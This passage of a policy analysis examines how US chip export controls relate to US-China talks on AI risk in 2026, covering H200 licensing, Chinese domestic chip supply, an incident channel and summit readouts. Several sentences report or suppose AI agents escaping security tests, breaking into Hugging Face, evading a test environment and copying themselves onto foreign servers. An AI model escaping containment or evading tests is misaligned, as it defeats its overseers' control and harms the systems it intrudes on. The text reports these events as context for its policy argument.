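Beijing then allowed small quantities. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of chips for training models (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). The total might stay under 200,000, and Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. Most of the chips that the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

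CNA carried a Reuters report in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, also said China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The Straits Times reported that Bessent described this on 20 November as a "paucity of orders", but Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's chips is high. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market in China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies have also ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that the controls allow, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to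 get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). Those orders are worth about $70 billion, though the buyers expect only tens of thousands of chips within four months. Companies in a long queue may order more than they need, so the figure probably overstates demand, but even a tenth of it would be about $7 billion.

The sales were also larger than Bessent's phrase suggests. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its data centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent the quarter before. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Spread over the stockpile of 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, far too little for an H200, so either Nvidia booked most of those sales at another time or Reuters' sources overestimated the number of chips.

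This makes the loosening a weaker test of the pressure claim. Chinese companies still had a severe shortage in November 2026, so the claim's prediction has not yet been tested. The loosening should be a better test of the hardening claim, which works through trust, because an American offer might build some trust even if few chips arrive. Beijing did agree to an AI dialogue four months after the January rule and to an incident channel four months after that. But it refused most of the chips throughout, which suggests the offer had not won it over.

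### Why Beijing holds the chips back

One reason is fear of tampering. The chips pass through the United States for testing, and Fudan University reports that this has increased Chinese concern about backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a device. BIS requires the testing laboratory to have no financial ties to the sale, but Beijing cannot confirm that nobody tampers with the chips. The same fear would be an obstacle to on-chip verification of a safety agreement, because a government that worries about what happens to a chip in an American laboratory will not readily accept chips designed to send information to outsiders.

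Beijing also objects to the terms. Chinese scholars at Fudan describe the revenue arrangements as a way for Washington to keep extracting value from China's computing industry. Beijing probably dislikes the duty to list remote users too, although the scholars do not mention it. ByteDance and Alibaba rent out computing power, so the list could give BIS the names of their Chinese customers.

A Chinese company that builds its data centres around American chips also depends on what Washington decides next. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within three months, and even McGuire called the administration's policy "incoherent". Xu argues that Chinese accelerators are weaker than imported ones but that their supply is guaranteed. He sells chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but the American record since 2025 supports his argument.

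Finally, whenever ByteDance installs an H200, Huawei or another Chinese maker may lose an order. In line with this concern, Beijing's instructions to companies allow some H200 imports for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, and steer inference to domestic processors. Inference orders give the Chinese makers income and experience while they catch up.

These reasons apply more to the government than to the companies. Alibaba and ByteDance want far more American chips than Beijing allows. But in any exchange of chips for safety commitments, the Chinese government would make the commitments, and it values the chips less than its companies do.

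### How much China can make for itself

Chinese makers supply a growing share of their home market. Buyers in China received 2.008 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, for a 34 per cent share. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, for a 28 per cent share. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together these five largest Chinese makers had 47 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent for all Chinese makers in 2025. Xu claims that Huawei already outsells Nvidia in China. IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead, although IDC did not say whether they include smuggled Nvidia chips.

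Unit counts overstate Huawei's position because they count weak and strong chips equally. Its estimated output of computing power is still only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI computing, identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit for now. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind. Xu admits that Huawei cannot meet demand even inside China.

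So China is replacing Nvidia in its own market while falling further behind the world's total. How long American chips will be useful in a bargain depends on which trend matters more. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the controls have slowed China's progress but only postpone the outcome. On that view, Washington can get less for easing them every year and should trade soon. McGuire expects the opposite. He told Mallaby that Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, according to Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times worse in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power at home to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, assuming Washington doesn't sell it much. If he is right, American chips will become more valuable to Beijing, and Washington has good reason to wait.

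Prices on the unofficial market support McGuire's argument for now. Huawei almost doubled its shipments within a year, yet the price of an H200 server tripled, which suggests that demand is growing faster than Chinese supply. But Beijing's refusal to let the stockpile into China shows that it won't necessarily buy American chips even when chips are scarce at home.

### Mallaby's trade and McGuire's warning

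Mallaby supported the chip controls in a January 2023 essay. By spring 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because of eight days in China promoting a book about AI. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations there and that people raised AI safety unprompted, contrary to what friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect. His translator warned him not to read too much into this, saying that an elite was discussing safety but the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

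He proposes an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Both governments would review AI models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines, and would stop developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful ones. Once anyone can download a model's weights, criminals can remove its safeguards and nobody can switch it off. Other countries would have to follow, he argues, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. If Beijing needed a "sweetener", he thinks removing or loosening the chip controls would be "a trade worth considering". He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain in force.

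Beijing would be giving up a lot. Chinese developers have won users around the world by publishing their weights, and Mallaby calls ending that practice a big change. He also thinks China may restrict its most dangerous models anyway, to protect its own internet. One Chinese chief executive told him he was unsure how long his company could keep publishing weights. In that case, Washington might be selling chips in return for something Beijing would have done anyway. Mallaby replies that an agreement would still be needed to set common standards and to keep China from restricting a dangerous model at home while letting its developers publish it abroad.

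A weak point in his argument is that Beijing has little reason to concede much for the removal of controls that hardly slow China down. He says the controls achieve little because China is only six months behind, so Washington would lose little by giving them up. The trade makes more sense if the controls are hurting China, but then they are also worth more to Washington.

McGuire, who disagrees with Mallaby, thinks Beijing would use such talks to extract concessions. Domino Theory reported that he would tighten the controls alongside the talks, partly so that the United States can write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He also told Mallaby that American companies are short of chips, so selling to China now leaves fewer for them.

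The Geneva talks support McGuire's warning, since the Chinese side pressed for relief from the controls. But if Beijing were using the talks to get American chips, it would be odd to turn away several hundred thousand H200s after Washington had agreed to sell them. McGuire could answer that Beijing is holding out for better chips. Washington has not agreed to sell the B30A, which has a more advanced design, and it still restricts the memory and machines that Chinese chipmakers need.

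### What Beijing would pay, in invented numbers

Mallaby's trade can be written as a comparison. Beijing accepts a safety commitment in return for chips when:

value of the chips × trust that Washington will keep supplying them > cost of the safety commitment

Trust is Beijing's own estimate, between 0 and 100 per cent. In this example, the chips' value is the part of Chinese demand that domestic makers cannot meet. All the numbers are invented.

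| Situation | Demand | Domestic supply | Value of the chips | Trust | Value × trust | Cost of the commitment | Does Beijing accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% | 36 | 20 | Yes |
| Domestic supply grows | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60% | 18 | 20 | No |
| Washington reverses its policy again | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30% | 18 | 20 | No |
| Domestic supply grows but demand doubles | 200 | 70 | 130 | 60% | 78 | 20 | Yes |
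| Domestic supply grows, milder commitment | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60% | 18 | 10 | Yes |

At 60 per cent trust, there is no deal once domestic supply passes about 67, because the remaining 33 units of need, multiplied by 0.6, are worth only about 20. Halving Beijing's trust lowers that value exactly as much as halving its remaining need, so an abrupt change of policy in Washington can reduce US leverage as much as years of growth at Huawei. The row in which demand doubles represents McGuire's forecast that the need for computing power will exceed anything Chinese factories can produce.

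In 2026 Washington offered the H200 without asking for any safety commitment, so the right-hand side of the example was zero, yet Beijing still refused most of the chips. Buying them must therefore have had drawbacks for Beijing that the example leaves out, such as the American terms and the orders that Huawei would lose. If these drawbacks come to 40, they outweigh the chips, which are worth only 36 to Beijing even at the starting point, and Beijing would not accept even a mild safety commitment in exchange. Washington probably could not have obtained any cooperation on AI risk by offering the H200 on its 2026 terms.

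### What a workable exchange would need

The public record contains no case in which Washington gave up a chip control and Beijing made a commitment on AI risk in return. Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in a bargain over magnets, and the H200 rule set no safety conditions. Beijing made its commitments on AI risk without getting chip concessions in exchange. The Shenzhen discussion of military AI came three days after a tightening of the controls, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Trump's remark that "something could happen" on chips means a private understanding is possible, but nothing the two governments did afterwards suggests there was one.

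This counts against the version of the pressure claim in which Beijing offers cooperation on safety to get chips. It does not show that such an exchange is impossible, because Washington has never publicly proposed one.

A workable exchange would have to offer something Beijing wants more than the H200. Epoch AI's finding about Huawei suggests high-bandwidth memory, or the machines to make it, which would support China's own industry instead of competing with it. These are also what Washington is least likely to sell. If the machines let China make its own memory, it would have less need of further American concessions, and Washington would have little left to offer in later talks.

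Beijing would also need reason to believe that supply would continue. BIS made its January rule without prior public comment and could reverse it in the same way. A multi-year licence would help a little and a law would help more, but in the spring of 2026 a House committee was advancing a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* instead suggests that, after a safety agreement, limits on computing power that apply equally to both countries should replace Washington's unilateral controls. That would address the Chinese complaint about accepting Washington's authority, but it would require American companies to accept the same limits.

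Washington also has reason for mistrust, because it cannot recall exported chips if China quietly stops testing its models as promised. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce this risk. Each quarter's shipment could depend on evidence that the largest developers in both countries had run agreed tests, for example on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Another option, which McGuire mentions in a different context, is to let Chinese companies rent American computing power that Washington can switch off. This would protect Washington well, but it would create the dependence that Beijing has been refusing.

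To exchange chips for cooperation on AI risk, the same negotiators would also have to handle both subjects. In 2024 Washington deliberately kept them separate, and in 2025 trade officials bargained over chips without discussing AI risk. By May 2026 Bessent was leading the economic negotiations and also represented Washington in the planned AI dialogue, so for the first time one senior American could have proposed that exchange.

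One argument against offering chips for cooperation on AI risk is that Beijing accepted the Lima sentence, the AI dialogue and the incident channel without receiving any. If Washington started offering chips for such steps, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next one until it received an offer. The modest exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander propose do not require chips. Offering them would make sense only for something Beijing has not been willing to give without them, such as a limit on its most powerful models that outsiders can check.

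## The talks reopened in 2026

When Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, Washington had licensed sales of the H200 but no Chinese buyer had received one. Beijing nevertheless announced new talks on AI risk before Washington did. On 19 May Guo Jiakun told reporters that Trump and Xi had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments.

The presidents met twice more that autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up both times. The US had partly loosened its chip controls four months before the Beijing meeting, and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen one. Talks that followed loosening can't be compared with talks that followed tightening in the Biden years, because Biden's officials only tightened the controls.

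### Beijing announces a dialogue alone

Geopolitechs noted that the White House did not formally confirm the dialogue in May, and Asia Society found in July that it still had not. Trump and Bessent confirmed it only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

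In May, Beijing seems to have been keener than Washington, at least about being seen to talk. It announced the agreement on its own, at the risk that Washington would deny it. Washington confirmed the agreement but would not do so in writing. The announcement was also useful to Beijing, since Guo described China and the United States as two major AI powers with a shared task.

The May meeting barely reached the second step of the five-step scale. Trump confirmed that he and Xi discussed risk, but nobody reported what Xi said about it. The dialogue was still only an intention, with no date or named officials.

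The pressure claim predicts that Beijing would lose interest in talks after the US loosened its chip controls, but Beijing moved towards them. This fits both the hardening and separation claims. It supports the hardening claim less strongly than it might, because Beijing was refusing most of the chips on offer, so the offer is unlikely to have won much trust.

In early June the Commerce Department moved in the other direction, acting to close what it regarded as loopholes in its chip rules, a smaller step than the main rounds of controls. The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded by demanding an end to "discriminatory measures" and did not mention the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Planning for the dialogue still continued. In August, The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks* cited people familiar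 with preparations for a September round, though neither government had confirmed a date. It also reported that Beijing had repeatedly pressed Washington to relax its limits on advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory.

### New York and Washington in September

The September round was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks, then adds in a single sentence that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents.

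This was probably the first official session on AI since Geneva, and China's delegation was much more senior. Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, while the head of a Foreign Ministry department had led the 2024 delegation. But He Lifeng had come to New York for the trade talks, so his rank is weak evidence of how much Beijing cared about AI.

The trade setting matters more, because it meant the same negotiators dealt with both chips and AI risk. According to Asia Society, the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had entrusted to Bessent, although the Treasury had not traditionally had a major role in AI.

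The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which they would discuss both the dangers and the "benefits" of the technology (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The "next exchange" was to take place by November, which implies that Washington counted an earlier one, most likely the conversation in New York. The two governments also agreed on a bilateral channel for incidents.

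The two governments did not agree on terminology. According to the White House, both leaders had decided to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement, as reported by Reuters, called the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, but did not adopt it. Chinese officials were still calling the forum an "AI dialogue mechanism" in October.

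The two governments also disagreed about what the dialogue was for. On 28 September Guo called it an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI, according to Yeni Şafak. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Because one side regards the dialogue as a start on world rules and the other as a substitute for them, they will have trouble agreeing on a rule, though they can still exchange information about accidents.

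The American text included the word "benefits", a change from 2024, when Washington excluded joint research and wanted to talk about safety. A Chinese delegate can now bring up access to technology because it falls within the agreed subject. Neither Stan nor Berkowitz reports any limits on models, rules on military use or concessions on chips.

### What would count as an incident

The White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA in October had different events in mind. Triolo thought an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents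 from deliberate attacks, and said anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders.

The channel's usefulness depends on the threshold for sending a warning. Suppose an American company loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent copies itself onto a server in Shanghai without damaging anything. Washington would stay silent under Chan's standard but warn Beijing under Triolo's. Beijing would then learn something about what the American model can do, how the company tests it and how its safeguards failed. A low threshold produces more warnings but makes each government reveal more to its main rival. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

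For that reason, agreeing to a channel is much weaker evidence of willingness than using one. On 17 November, two months after the New York talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, so the September agreement reached the fourth step only on paper.

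On the available evidence, what happened in September best fits the separation claim. Beijing had asked for relief on chips and memory. Neither side announced any, but Beijing still accepted the dialogue and the channel. The pressure claim predicts that Beijing would have received relief in exchange, and if the controls had hardened Beijing's position, it would have delayed the dialogue. The summit also extended the trade truce, so Beijing might have accepted the AI items as part of a package that gave it calmer trade. No one has reported such a deal, and it would have been over tariffs and minerals, not chips.

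Beijing gave a clearer sign on 20 October, after Washington had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and had sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the measures discriminatory suppression and demanded that Washington revoke them. In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the Americans would "make good use" of the AI dialogue. The measures were not chip controls, but they directly affected Chinese AI companies, and the ministry did not make the talks depend on their removal.

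### The rule of 16 November

BIS closed a large gap in its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. For years it had advised companies that export law did not cover the sale of computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre even if exporting those chips to China was illegal. The new rule departs from that advice (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

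Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Nvidia's older H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 of those. Running nonstop, 750 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for modest projects, but not enough in one place to train a leading model. BIS also counts the combined computing power of data centres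 that share work, so a developer cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a run between neighbouring sites.

BIS extended the requirement to chips already abroad. A data centre's owner needs permission if the centre later begins renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. BIS also formally withdrew the worldwide licensing scheme it had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

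BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and did not mention the AI talks. Oddly, it also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it. Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent had pushed the rule through.

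The American who led the AI talks with Beijing was also behind the tightening of chip controls. He could have linked the two directly by offering to hold the rule back in return for a commitment on AI risk. There is no sign that he did, and Washington did not publicly use the rule to bargain over AI risk.

Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, blamed the timing on the scandal at Nvidia, VOA reported. Chen Hong of East China Normal University took a similar view in Global Times, calling the rule hasty and attributing it to domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments.

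Their agreement matters for the hardening claim, which depends on what Beijing infers about American motives. Chinese officials can infer less about the sincerity of American safety proposals from a rule they attribute to a quarrel in Washington than from one they believe was planned. But Chen also called the underlying policy technological containment, so in his view the quarrel affected the date but not the purpose.

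### How Beijing reacted

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of American law against conduct in other countries. He said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings and that China would take "necessary steps".

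The Commerce Ministry was more specific. It threatened countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way" and asked the Americans to return to settling differences by consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that the threat was made close to the date of the summit. Neither ministry threatened the meeting or the AI dialogue, and a week later the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

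Beijing had good reasons to wait that have nothing to do with AI risk. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, but Reuters reported that data centres already serving Chinese AI companies would have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Trump and Xi expected to meet in Miami in December, the trade truce expires on 10 January, and BIS was taking comments until 19 January. Chinese officials therefore had about three months to get the rule softened before Chinese companies lost chips they were already renting. Their restraint in November came before the rule had hurt those companies, and they may behave differently once Alibaba and ByteDance lose rented chips.

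### Three accounts of one hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and warm opening remarks, with the chip rule in the background.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Separately, Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". This was a change for Trump, who had long treated regulation as something that would help China. KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

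Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes neither of these. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan, but it was for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically.

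| | Bessent, 20 November | Trump, 20 November | Xinhua, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the presidents agreed on AI | No major military operation without a human involved | To set up "joint guardrails" | Nothing specific; Xi asked for more coordination |
| Subject | Military use | AI in general | AI in general |
| Chips | H200 is the most China can buy; rented access "curtailed" | China should get only "older chips", or none | Not mentioned |

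In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump names "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy, while Xi says "artificial intelligence". This suggests that Chinese editors will print the American term, but only when attributing it to an American. The report also lists some of the Chinese officials present, including Wang Yi and He Lifeng, but none from the science ministry or the regulators that had sent people to Geneva.

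Bessent's own wording also varied. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and at another that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. A general who ordered an attack and then let a swarm of drones pick its own targets would violate the first version but satisfy the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has wanted AI precisely to decide faster than its opponents. The first version would therefore constrain it, while the second would constrain it very little, since no army lets software decide to start a major operation. If Xi accepted only the second, we can learn as little from his agreement as from the Lima sentence.

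Xi's sentence is easier to judge because it repeats a phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China published that initiative before the US tightened its chip controls several times and loosened them once, so the repetition slightly supports the separation claim.

More surprisingly, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit includes no complaint from Xi about the controls, although the US had tightened them three days earlier. On trade, according to Xinhua, he asked only that the two sides "address each other's concerns". In Lima, after more than a year with no new round of controls, he had objected to "small yard, high fences", according to the Chinese readout. If the controls had hardened Beijing's position on AI, one would expect the Shenzhen readout to show it. Xi may have protested in private and kept it out of print to avoid spoiling a summit he was hosting.

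The meeting is also limited as evidence because Xi was hosting it. Refusing to see the American president at a summit in his own country would have been drastic, and most versions of the hardening claim could be true without such a refusal. But Xi brought up AI when he did not have to. The Shenzhen meeting reaches the third step if Bessent described the agreement correctly, and otherwise the second.

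Nothing public connects Xi's reported agreement on military AI with chips. The timing could support the pressure claim, since on Bessent's account Xi made the concession three days after BIS published a tighter rule. But three days is very little time for a new rule to change a position on military doctrine, and Bessent had announced human judgment as a topic before the rule came out. Chinese officials may have expected the rule, though, which the House of Representatives had wanted since January, when it passed a bill on remote access.

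### Whether the November round met

Besides the leaders' meeting, the White House had promised an exchange under the new dialogue by November, and experts told VOA they expected it around the APEC summit. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times. A week later EconoTimes still listed the talks as due.

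There seems to be no public record of a separate session. Xinhua's reports, Bessent's interview and the accounts of Trump's briefing don't mention one, and no list of delegates or results has appeared. By contrast, the Board of Trade, another product of the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Expectations for the AI round had been low. Sam Bresnick of CSET had told VOA that starting a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit".

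The two governments may have counted the presidents' hour, or a talk between Bessent and He Lifeng on its margins, as the promised exchange. They may also have been unready. Asia Society had found that neither had an institution equipped to run such talks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that knows most about testing advanced models, lost its new director four days into the job in April. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. Trump replaced the White House cyber director in the same weeks as the summit.

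The remaining possibility is that Beijing put the session off because of the 16 November rule. If the hardening claim is right, a snub to Trump is less likely than a cordial leaders' meeting followed by a delay in the officials' talks, as happened after Geneva. Chinese scholars gave no hint of such a delay. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that Washington should take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused, but he did not suggest suspending any talks. There is no account of who proposed or declined a date, so the missing session is only slight evidence for the hardening claim, and it is the only such evidence from the autumn of 2026.

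## Explanations other than chip controls

The chip rule of 16 November is only one possible reason why no separate AI session seems to have taken place that month. The Americans may not have been ready for one, and the two presidents already planned to meet again in December. Most other events in the AI risk talks also have explanations that do not involve chips, although the dates rule out some of these explanations.

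### New models and runaway agents

Beijing may have become more willing to negotiate simply because it became more afraid of AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, and five weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel.

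Mythos cannot explain why the presidents met in Beijing. *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit* (Gandhi, 2025) reported that Trump had accepted Xi's invitation the previous November. Chinese specialists were also asking for talks before the model appeared. According to AI Safety in China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for a revival of the official AI dialogue, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February.

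Mythos seems to have changed more minds in Washington. According to Fudan University, Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". Days before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the administration was considering government reviews of new models before release.

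The Hugging Face attack came two months after the May agreement, so it can explain only what followed. Even the idea of an incident channel predated the attack. On the eve of the May summit, Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian account of a *New York Times* report, mentioned that the governments were discussing a channel for experts to exchange risk assessments. Xiao also proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents that week. The attack gave the two governments a vivid example of what the channel would be for, which probably helped.

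Fear did not make the meetings happen sooner. In May Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started after 18 weeks, ten weeks after the attack and days before the Washington summit.

Some Chinese officials worried mainly about what Americans could do with these models. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* notes that Chen's essay put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, and did not mention human extinction. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and wondered why Anthropic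 denied China access to it, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported. Officials with this fear would want access to the model or better defences, but not necessarily joint rules.

Others warned about losing control of AI. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American break-outs. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that on 15 September Guo, asked about warnings from the American AI industry, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

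*Science and Technology Daily*, which China's science ministry publishes, gave a sober technical account of the attack, while Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in the *Global Times* article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, used it to argue against the American restrictions. Hugging Face had analysed the break-in with a Chinese model after leading American ones refused the task, and the experts *Global Times* consulted concluded that blocking technology cannot address global AI risks. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* judged that Beijing understood the danger but did not yet feel any urgency.

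Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before 2026. An AI safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Four months earlier, a delegation that included this regulator had, by American accounts, dismissed such worries as academic. A new version of the framework in September 2025 added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence. The third, in September 2026, warned of a "self-accelerating trend" that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The warnings became sharper each year, both after the US tightened chip controls in December 2024 and after it loosened them in January 2026, which suggests that this concern did not depend on changes in chip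 policy.

The controls may still affect how much Beijing fears AI. Many American researchers worry about a point at which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people lose control. Chan writes that Chinese companies think this point is a long way off, partly because they have so little computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree. Huawei's Eric Xu similarly said that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If Chan and Xu are right, a chip shortage makes Beijing less willing to negotiate without making it more suspicious of Washington. This would support the hardening claim for a different reason, as Xiaomeng Lu's observation about China's progress did.

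Beijing's fear of AI may grow as Chinese models improve. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British government test environment. But the models of spring 2026 and the July attack came too late to explain the meetings in Woodside, Geneva and Lima in 2023 and 2024.

### The summit calendar

When two presidents meet, their officials need something to announce. A sentence on AI is convenient because it costs no money and needs no legislation. The meeting also gives officials a deadline, which a working group lacks when it meets on its own.

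Every bilateral agreement on AI risk between the US and China since 2022 came at a leaders' meeting. Officials held the Geneva talks to carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, and the New York session prepared for the Washington summit. The leaders had many occasions to meet in 2026. In November 2025, Bessent had said that Trump and Xi might meet four times the following year, which would give the relationship "great stability".

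Xi's September visit also helps explain why Beijing sometimes kept its complaints quiet. Bloomberg's sources said in August that China wanted a fairly warm atmosphere before the visit and a "win-win" approach to the AI talks. That month He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent and Greer about American economic restrictions, but neither side's summary of the call mentioned AI. The same caution could explain Xi's public silence on chips in Shenzhen.

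Not every summit produced a result on AI risk, however. The Bali meeting of November 2022 didn't, but it took place two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few governments treated the subject as urgent. The more serious exception is the Busan meeting of October 2025, which produced results on other subjects but none on AI risk.

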